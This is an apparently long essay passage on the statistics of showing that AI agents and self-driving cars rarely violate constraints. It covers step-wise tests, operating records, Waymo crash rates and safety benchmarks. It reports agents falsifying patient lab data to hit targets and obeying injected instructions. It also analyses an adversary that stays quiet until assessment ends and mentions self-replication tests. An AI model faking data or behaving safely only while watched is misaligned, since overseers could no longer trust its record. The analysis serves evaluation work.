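A step that is rare in tests can also be common in reality. An agent that comes across an exported file may ignore it, but an agent that exported the data itself may have done so to upload it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an extreme case, in which a hidden cause determines at the start of each run whether every step will succeed. If that cause is present in 1% of runs, each of two steps has a probability of 1% when tested separately. The probability of both steps occurring in the same run is also 1%, which is 100 times the product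 of their separate probabilities.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared step-by-step estimates with whole episodes in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They studied capabilities rather than constraint violations, but the calculation is the same. On each of ten tasks, they ran 100 complete episodes and 100 tests of every step, starting later steps from states that the agent had reached in earlier runs. When a complete episode counted as a success only if the agent went through all the steps in order, the step-by-step estimate was accurate for nine of the ten tasks.

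When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low for seven tasks, because agents often reached the answer without completing every step. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a strict sequence, so they expect larger errors on more complex work. Underestimating how often an agent violates a constraint makes the agent look safer than it is. In the example, an agent might paste customer records into an email without creating a file, and neither test would detect it.

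Results from whole episodes can also mislead. In a test of security agents, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information it had found earlier, but in most failures it had never found the information. Similarly, an agent may have a clean record because it wasn't competent enough to reach a point where it could break the rule. Tests that start from prepared states show whether it would break the rule at that point, so they are useful even when their results can't be multiplied together.

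### Many attempts, with and without saved progress

The bound of 0.0099% applies to one pass through both steps. Over many attempts, the risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when an attempt fails. Suppose it makes 100 attempts, counting each try at either step as one. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the chance that it ever completes both steps is at most about 1%. If it keeps its progress, for example because a file exported in one episode is still there in the next, it only has to succeed at each step once, and the chance could be as high as 26%.

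*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies this reasoning to a published test of whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could copy themselves to new computers and acquire resources. One task had four steps, and both models failed all ten tests of each step. The goal is to find how many attempts the agent could make while we remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1%.

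If every failure resets all progress, the record covers 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10, because the agent can then complete the task with four successes spread across any of the attempts. The record is compatible with a success probability of 8.8% at each step, which gives a 0.8% chance of four or more successes in 10 attempts but a 1.2% chance in 11.

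The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. For four steps, a million attempts and a 0.01% limit on the risk, about 1,200 clean tests are enough when failures reset everything, but about 16 million are needed when the agent keeps its progress. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether any memory, saved files or stolen passwords carry over from one episode to the next. Clearing them between episodes reduces both the risk and the number of clean tests needed.

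All these figures assume that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, whatever has happened before. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calls this the transport assumption and states that the tests don't check it. The assumption would be false for an agent that learns from failed attempts or one with a hidden intention that persists across attempts. The calculation also leaves out alternative routes to the goal, which Højmark and colleagues found to be common.

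### Extrapolating from repairs

A reliability growth model predicts a program's failure rate from how the rate fell as engineers removed earlier bugs. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, ran programs repeatedly on random inputs to measure these rates well. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly with the number of bugs removed. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar tracking software, found a similar pattern.

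Butler and Finelli used the data to ask whether such a trend could show the extreme reliability that aircraft software needs. One program had these failure rates.

| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.077% |

A straight line through the logarithms implies that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. By this trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the 23rd bug would take an expected 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure. Across the six programs in the data, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system that receives one input a minute and is tested at 1,000 times real-time speed, it would take between 19 and 66 years.

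These figures assume that the line continues far beyond the data. For the program in the table, it would have to hold for another 11 orders of magnitude, or more than seven with the slow system's easier target. The table gives reason to doubt that it would. Removing the second and third bugs cut the failure rate by factors of 9 and 41, but none of the next three repairs cut it by more than 1.8. Yet the fitted line predicts that the next rate will be 0.0063%, a twelvefold drop from the last measurement. If later repairs instead reduced the rate at the average pace of the last three, the program would need about 65 more to reach the target.

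Even a correct trend saves only some of the testing time, because engineers still have to wait for each failure before they can fix its cause. For the program in the table, an ordinary failure-free test at 95% confidence would take about ten times as long as the wait for the last bug. A tenfold saving doesn't help when the test would take millions of years, but it could matter for an AI agent with a moderate target.

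Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend growth models to AI and count retraining, policy changes and tighter controls as repairs. They fitted trends to reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The number of these events per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and about 2% a month for Waymo. Waymo's trend looked close to significant until they allowed for the events being more irregular than the simplest model assumes. Cruise's trend was clear, but given its margin of error, a tenfold improvement at that pace would take anywhere from two to four years. These events aren't crashes, so their trend doesn't show how the crash rate changed.

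Suppose an agent's violation rate starts at 10%, and developers patch it after every violation, dividing the rate by four each time. They will need about 3,400 episodes on average to find five violations. The fifth patch should then bring the rate to 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation to show directly. But the developers know only how long each version ran before its first violation. A single wait is compatible with rates from about a fortieth of the rate estimated from it to 3.7 times that estimate, so they can't be sure that each patch divided the rate by four.

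The prediction also assumes that the fifth patch worked. As with any repair, episodes run before the patch can't show that. If the patch did nothing, the rate is still 0.04%. Even to show that the rate is now below 0.04%, the final version would have to complete about 7,700 episodes without a violation, more than twice as many as all the earlier versions ran combined.

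## Records from real operation

Once people start using an agent, it soon completes far more episodes than any test includes. The distribution of tasks and conditions it meets in real use is its operational profile. A test designer has to guess this profile and may leave out some kinds of task. Operating records sample the profile directly. A kind of task that makes up one episode in 10,000 will appear about 100 times in a million episodes, whether or not anyone expected it. But nobody controls the conditions, because developers update the agent and users change how they use it. Violations can also go unnoticed.

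### When operating history counts as evidence

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has an annex on judging existing software by its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and explain what a calculation from operating history requires. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with its own limit on how often a safety function may fail. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the number of hours a continuously running function must operate without failure to meet each level.

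| Level | Limit on failures per hour | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

The 95% column comes from applying the rule of three to hours of operation. For level 4, 10,000 copies would have to run for 3.4 years without a failure. Functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, would have to handle between 30 and 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence.

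These figures apply only under strict conditions.

- Future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- The probability of failure must stay constant, so an assessor can't simply add up hours from different versions.
- Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, without false alarms.
- Each run must start from a known state, with nothing left over from earlier runs.
- No hidden feature of the surroundings may affect the result.

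The last condition is hard to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

They insist that the first condition requires identical distributions, not just similar ones. In some critical software, a special combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the software stops doing its normal job. The operating history won't normally include this mode. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though all other inputs are the same as before.

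Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same standard to an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what level 3 requires at 99% confidence. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one input, and such a long sequence almost never occurs twice. They conclude that future use would have to consist of exactly the recorded sequences, which nobody could show. This seems too strict, because a bound from random sampling requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but not to repeat them.

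A small change in use also has a limited effect. If a share δ of future episodes are of kinds that the record doesn't cover, and the rest follow the old distribution with violation rate r, the new rate is at most

(1 − δ) × r + δ.

An agent with no violations in 30,000 episodes has a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on its violation rate. If one future episode in 1,000 involves a new kind of task, the bound rises to 0.11%, because the agent might violate its constraints in every such episode. A longer record of the old kinds of task would hardly lower this bound, since almost all of it comes from the new kind.

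### How many miles a comparison takes

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because some companies publish both their crashes and the miles their cars have driven. In a 2016 study for RAND, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock examined how far such cars would have to drive to show they are safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain that the study's model suits a car that stays the same and drives in constant conditions.

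US traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car's rate is below this takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If a car's true rate is 20% lower and the human rate counts as known, the formula for comparing two agents loses one of its two variance terms and gives

n = 6.18 × 0.8 / (0.2² × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸),

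or about 11 billion miles for 80% power.

It takes much less driving to show a larger improvement or to test for a more frequent event. Suppose human drivers would average 6.3 events over some distance. A car no better than they are would have two or fewer only 5% of the time, while a car with an 80% lower rate would have two or fewer 87% of the time. The table gives this distance for each kind of event. The crash rates are benchmarks from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and the death rate is the national one.

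| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million | 3 days |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million | 8 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 580 million | 3 years |

The last column uses the fleet's recent pace of about 3.9 million miles a week. The fleet's driverless total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026.

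### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, as a number and as a percentage. The counts below are calculated from those figures, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
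|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Treating the human rate as known makes little difference. In a worked example, Waymo varied the number of miles behind the human benchmark and found that the interval hardly changed above 100 million miles. The actual benchmark covers 17.8 billion miles.

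Chance therefore can't explain the reductions in injuries, including serious ones. But at the national rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower death rate with 95% confidence. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of the first 7.1 million miles that already found 80% fewer injury crashes. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.5 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no serious-injury crashes would have shown little about how often they occur.

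#### The choice of benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also matches vehicle and road types, as does *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The comparison depends heavily on location because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 90% below the San Francisco figure and 66% below the Phoenix one.

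A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3.

Human drivers also don't report every crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police records are thought to miss. Without this correction, the expected number would drop from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes this way, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to it.

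Until June 2025, US rules made companies report almost any contact with a driverless car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used the descriptions in these reports to select the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles. That makes about 64 Waymo crashes and a 95% interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction.

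The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which crashes to count. The researchers considered fewer than a fifth of the crashes of fully driverless Waymo cars reportable. If they had counted all of them, Waymo's rate would have been around seven per million miles, well above the human rate.

#### Objections and replies

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but it doesn't show whether they drive better than a careful person. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer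 than drivers of the newest vehicles. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

A driverless car has no driver to injure and often no passenger either, which could by itself reduce injury crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats aren't the main cause, since airbag crashes would otherwise have fallen much less.

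The record also combines many software versions. Waymo says that dividing it by version would leave too few miles in each part, and that recent driving makes up much of the total. About 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But the record is an average over past versions, and a new version could be worse. Waymo relies on separate checks before release to rule this out. According to the earlier table, two months of driving with the whole fleet on one version could be enough to show an 80% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but not in deaths.

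Only three serious-injury crashes are on record, so a few doubtful cases could change the estimate. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one. Five more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%, which would still be large.

Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, object that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Both have led safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They want companies to consider the safety of passengers and people nearby as well as crashes. Driving more miles can't answer their objection, which is about what counts as a violation.

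### When minor events can stand in for severe ones

Comparing injury crashes gives an answer some 350 times sooner than comparing deaths. An evaluator who uses injury crashes to draw a conclusion about deaths has to assume that the same share of injury crashes is fatal for both kinds of driver. Under that assumption, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 82% reduction in deaths.

Waymo's figures allow a check at the next lower level of severity. Serious crashes make up 5.7% of injury crashes for human drivers but only 1.6% for Waymo. If Waymo's share had been 5.7%, it would have had about ten serious crashes instead of three, and the chance of three or fewer would have been below 1%. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, although differences in reporting may contribute to it. In this case, the improvement in injury crashes understates the improvement in serious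 ones.

The shares can differ partly because Waymo's vehicles and human drivers crash in different ways. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections compared with an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of it. Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the human injury crashes and 48% of Waymo's.

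The assumption can also lead us to underestimate deaths. Suppose a car prevents 80% of every kind of human crash, but a software fault kills one person per 100 million miles. The fault would raise the car's injury-crash rate from 0.75 to 0.76 per million miles, too small a change to notice. But its death rate would be 1.22 per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate. Waymo argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal human crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from those causes, but the cars could still cause deaths in new ways.

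The same applies to an office agent that often reads files without permission but rarely deletes them. An update that halves the unauthorised reads will also halve the deletions only if both come from the same mistakes in the same proportions.

### What the log leaves out

A violation rate calculated from operating records needs violations and episodes from the same operation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides self-driving incidents from a public database by 23.4 million test miles and gets 1.67 per million miles. The paper warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California. It also compares this rate with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, although the database includes near misses and software anomalies. A confidence interval would not correct either mismatch. The paper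 finds that incidents rose slightly over time while incidents per mile fell, but neither trend is distinguishable from no change.

The best estimate of an AI agent's violation rate would come from a random sample of its sessions. If reviewers checked a million independent sessions and found 20 violations, the 95% interval would run from 12 to 31 per million, provided they missed none. If the 20 violations came from user complaints instead, they would show only that at least 20 had occurred. If a few users account for many of the sessions, the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling whole users.

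The log should also record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which relies on worst-case priors, to compare logs that record the type of failure with logs that don't. The two kinds of log give the same result as long as there are no failures.

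Suppose the monitor misses a danger. The assessor was 90% confident that the monitor met its target. Under one prior that fits this belief, a good monitor fails only through needless interventions, so the missed danger proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. If the log recorded only "a failure", a good monitor could have caused it by intervening needlessly, so later successes would restore confidence. The less detailed log therefore gives the more favourable result, even though the method is meant to be cautious.

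Confidence can recover with the detailed log if the assessor rules out failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵ for each type. In one example, recovery takes about ten trillion further correct decisions, about 1,000 times the number calculated from the less detailed log. These numbers come from worst-case priors and don't predict how a real monitor would behave. If the types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

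The type can be hard to record because, once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation. The same difficulty arises when a filter blocks an agent's action. Salako and Muhammad don't model wrong labels. Their results also hold only between significant software updates.

### When an attacker waits for the test to end

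Bounding a future violation rate requires assuming that the rate doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. An attacker can make that assumption false. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can influence what an agent receives, but does nothing until the agent has passed its assessment. Until the attacker interferes, the agent behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking, so no test of its behaviour can distinguish the two.

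Suppose an agent that nobody attacks passes with probability at least 1 − γ and may then complete H episodes without inspection. If the attack raises its violation rate from p to v, the attacker can cause an expected

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

additional violations or more. With 1,000 episodes, a rise from 0.1% to 10% and a 95% chance of passing, this comes to 94. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so 30,000 clean test episodes protect no better than 300 if the chance of passing is the same. The certificate still correctly limits the violation rate during the assessment, but there is no fixed rate to carry over to later use.

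A long operating record is no better if inspection then stops, because the attacker can wait longer, but continued inspection does help. Singh proves that if a monitor keeps counting violations and can permanently withdraw the agent's permission to operate, the total excess of violations over a chosen reference rate stays within roughly the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, that limit grows only about tenfold. However, withdrawing permission reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the scoring.

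## What published safety benchmarks can support

Most public evidence about whether AI agents keep to their constraints comes from benchmarks, which range from 40 scenarios to several thousand test cases. A small benchmark can distinguish agents whose violation rates are far apart. Benchmarks are often too small to support claims about rare violations or small differences between agents, but people use them for those claims too.

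### A clean record on ODCV-Bench

ODCV-Bench, by Li and colleagues, tests agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 changed the other 25 patients' laboratory results to make them eligible. Each scenario has one wording that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only describes what depends on reaching it, so a full test of a model takes 80 runs.

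Of the 12 current models, only Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations. The table gives three 95% intervals for its violation rate.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap over scenarios | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, treating the 80 runs as independent | 0% to 4.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson, counting the 40 scenarios | 0% to 8.8% |

A bootstrap interval is meaningless when a record contains no violations, and Li and colleagues print theirs with a note that gives the 8.8% figure instead. The 8.8% limit is safer because it allows for the similarity between a scenario's two wordings. It also applies to the rate per run, which can't exceed the share of scenarios with a violation. These intervals are two-sided. One-sided 95% bounds, which put the whole 5% error at the upper end, are 3.7% for runs and 7.2% for scenarios.

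Llama 4 Maverick had the next-lowest rate, with 12 violations in 74 valid runs, or 16.2%. The published interval for its difference from Opus 4.7 runs from 7.8 to 26.0 percentage points. This is also the interval for Llama's own rate, because the bootstrap treats Opus 4.7's rate as exactly zero. An exact test avoids this problem. Llama's 12 violations fall in ten scenarios, and Opus 4.7 had none in any of them, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2^10, or 0.2%. The difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for comparing Opus 4.7 with each of the 11 other models. To remain significant after a correction for all 66 pairs of models, it would need 12 such scenarios.

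The same data can't show that Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a single violation. The published difference is −1.3 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 0. The upper end is also a product of the bootstrap, because no resample contains a violation by Opus 4.7, so the interval couldn't extend above zero even if the new version were worse. With only one violation in total, an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 50%. If Opus 4.5 really violates its constraints in 1.25% of runs and Opus 4.7 never does, an evaluator would need about 630 scenarios, each run once with each model, for an 80% chance of a significant two-sided result.

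The two good results also don't imply that the versions between them were as good. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports violations in 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on the same scenarios. Scoring differences probably don't explain this, because the two papers' rates for each of the seven models they share differ by at most about four percentage points.

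ODCV-Bench can detect large changes between model versions. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and the interval for the increase runs from 4.9 to 26.2 points. The rate rose by 22.8 points from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, with an interval from 11.3 to 34.8. But a drop of 11.8 points between two versions of Gemini Pro could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B have the same rate, 43.8%, but the interval for their difference extends 16.2 points in either direction.

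These figures depend on how the runs were scored. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judge models agreed on whether the run was a violation, and agreement between any two judges ranged from 86.5% to 95.1%. Li and colleagues left out each judge's verdicts on its own model. Including them would have cleared six of 318 runs, none by Opus 4.7. Three of the six came from a single scenario, so at least some of the disagreement was about how to apply the rule to a particular situation. The verdicts could be wrong despite the high agreement, because no person checked them and the judges would still agree if all four missed the same kind of violation.

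According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark can be used to compare models on its scenarios, check for changes between versions, and measure how wording affects the results. They say it doesn't certify general safety or cover every way an agent could go wrong. They set the models to choose the most likely output at each step, so the results don't show how often an agent would violate its constraints when its outputs vary from run to run.

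The rates also depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. In two of them, the agent checks whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models violated constraints in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A benchmark with more scenarios like the journal submission would have a higher overall rate. Nearly half of the 40 scenarios in this one are about healthcare and drug trials.

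### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Most of the well-known safety benchmarks test how a model responds to single prompts. Kaur calculated what eight of them could show given their size. The table gives results for four, including the chance that a model with a stated harm rate would produce no harmful responses during the test.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Clean record at a 1% harm rate | Clean record at a 0.1% harm rate |
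|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts that a 1% target requires, but none has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one model's harm rate of 1% and another's of 0.5%.

Even these power figures are too high for the smallest suites. Kaur used an approximate test that counts three harmful responses against none as significant. But if two equally safe models produced three harmful responses in total, a given model would have none of them one time in eight. The exact test requires at least five against none, and with 250 prompts per model its power is only about 4%.

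The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions. Kaur took them from published estimates, which are scarce for recent models, and applied the same rates to every suite. Only the number of prompts is specific to each suite, so the audit measures the suites' size, not their quality. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites would have enough statistical power. XSTest tests whether models wrongly refuse 250 safe requests, not whether they cause harm, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

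Kaur also measured how closely prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 queries from a public collection of real conversations. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Measured by meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as either was from the real queries, so they don't appear to sample a common population of prompts.

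This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't show how far their harm rates are from those in real use, because how similar two sets of prompts are in wording doesn't determine how similar their harm rates are. The collection also contains mostly ordinary requests. As Kaur notes, an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from these and still resemble what real attackers write, and there is no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

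### Ten thousand episodes of a simulated robot

Testing a simulated robot takes few resources, so researchers who train agents by trial and error can run many more episodes. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared eight training methods on two tasks. In one, a vehicle has to stay in its lane while following a route that leaves the lane. In the other, a drone has to stay below a ceiling while following a loop that rises above it. They trained ten agents with each method and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 episodes per method and task. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation for five of the methods.

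| Method | Vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for violations | 100% | 99.9% |
| Limit on average cost | 30.0% | 58.6% |
| MPS, an earlier method designed to guarantee safety | 97.8% | 100% |
| CBF-RL, another such method | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL, the new method | 100% | 100% |

If ten agents trained by the same method each complete 1,000 test episodes without a violation, the results show with 95% confidence that a given agent's violation rate is below 0.3%. Pooling all 10,000 episodes shows, with the same confidence, that the ten agents' average rate is below 0.03%. But for claims about the training method, the sample is only ten agents. A method that produced a bad agent a quarter of the time would still have a 5.6% chance of producing ten good ones.

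In the drone task, the method that limits average cost has a 95% interval of 19% to 100% for its typical agent's share of safe episodes. Some training runs evidently produced safe agents and others very unsafe ones.

Even 10,000 episodes can't show which method is safest if none of the methods violates a constraint. Yun and colleagues therefore compare the safe methods by how closely they follow the intended route, and PS2-RL does best in the drone task. The heavy-penalty method has no proof of safety, but it also had no violations in the vehicle task. In the drone task, its worst violation was only four millimetres above the ceiling, which a yes-or-no count doesn't show.

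The main support for PS2-RL is a proof that the agent never leaves the safe region if it starts where a backup controller can rescue it. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known, and the simulator uses the same equations. The episodes without violations therefore help check the program, but they don't test whether the equations describe a real drone.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the motion from recorded data instead of requiring known equations, and adds a safety margin for the model's uncertainty. When no available action satisfies the safety condition, the filter allows a breach but selects an action intended to keep it small. A method like this depends more on testing, because both the learned model and the fallback can fail.

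### A close comparison: 0.4% against 1.3%

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, report a much smaller difference. Their agents play a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. A standard method limits the average number of kills, while their new method sets a limit of one kill per episode. The two groups earned nearly the same average score. The new method's agents killed more than one animal in 0.4% of about 2,400 episodes, compared with 1.3% for the standard method's agents.

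These shares correspond to about 10 and 31 episodes. If episodes were independent draws from two fixed agents, the conditional test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.15%, and the ratio of the two rates would be between about 0.14 and 0.67. The difference between these two agents is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The episodes come from only three training runs per method, too few for a two-sided test based on the agents' ranking alone to find a significant difference. Singh and colleagues compare the average number of kills in each agent's worst tenth of episodes, which was 1.04 for the new method and 1.14 for the standard one. Their t-test on the training runs corresponds to a p-value of roughly 2%, but this assumes that each method's values follow a bell curve, and three values are too few to check that. Each training run takes about three hours on one graphics processor, so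 ten runs of each method would take about 60 hours. These runs would improve the evidence far more than another 2,400 episodes from the same agents.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. Agents trained by either method killed at least one animal in roughly half of their episodes. In one published table, the shares were 56% for the new method and 48% for the standard one. If any kill counted as a violation, the new method would lose its advantage and might do worse than the standard one. The published claim is about a budget of one kill, which the new method was designed to respect, whereas the standard method was designed to limit the average.

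### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

People who call one agent safer than another often mean safer in general. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks agree on which models are safer. The four were AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which measure whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read; and ODCV-Bench. The table shows the rate of unsafe results for four of the models.

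| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the four benchmark rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They got 0.10, whereas four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average.

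Larger samples could remove part of this disagreement. InjecAgent used 50 cases per model, and ten of the 11 models in the agreement calculation had no unsafe results, so it barely ranked them. AgentDojo, by contrast, used 250 cases per model, and its rankings were similar across four of its five simulated workplaces. More cases would make its ranking more precise but would not bring it closer to the other benchmarks' rankings.

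The AgentDojo scores should be checked, because three models that followed every hidden instruction in AgentDojo resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score recorded successful attacks instead of blocked ones, the ranking would be reversed. They cite the consistent results across workplaces as evidence that the vulnerability is real, but a reversed score would produce equally consistent results.

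Benchmarks other than AgentDojo also disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 older models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, in which a model judges whether recorded runs of other agents were unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless runs as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

Some of these differences come from the scoring. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe runs that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that calls every run unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can somewhat distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. More test cases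 would make the score estimates more precise but wouldn't change which behavior scores well.

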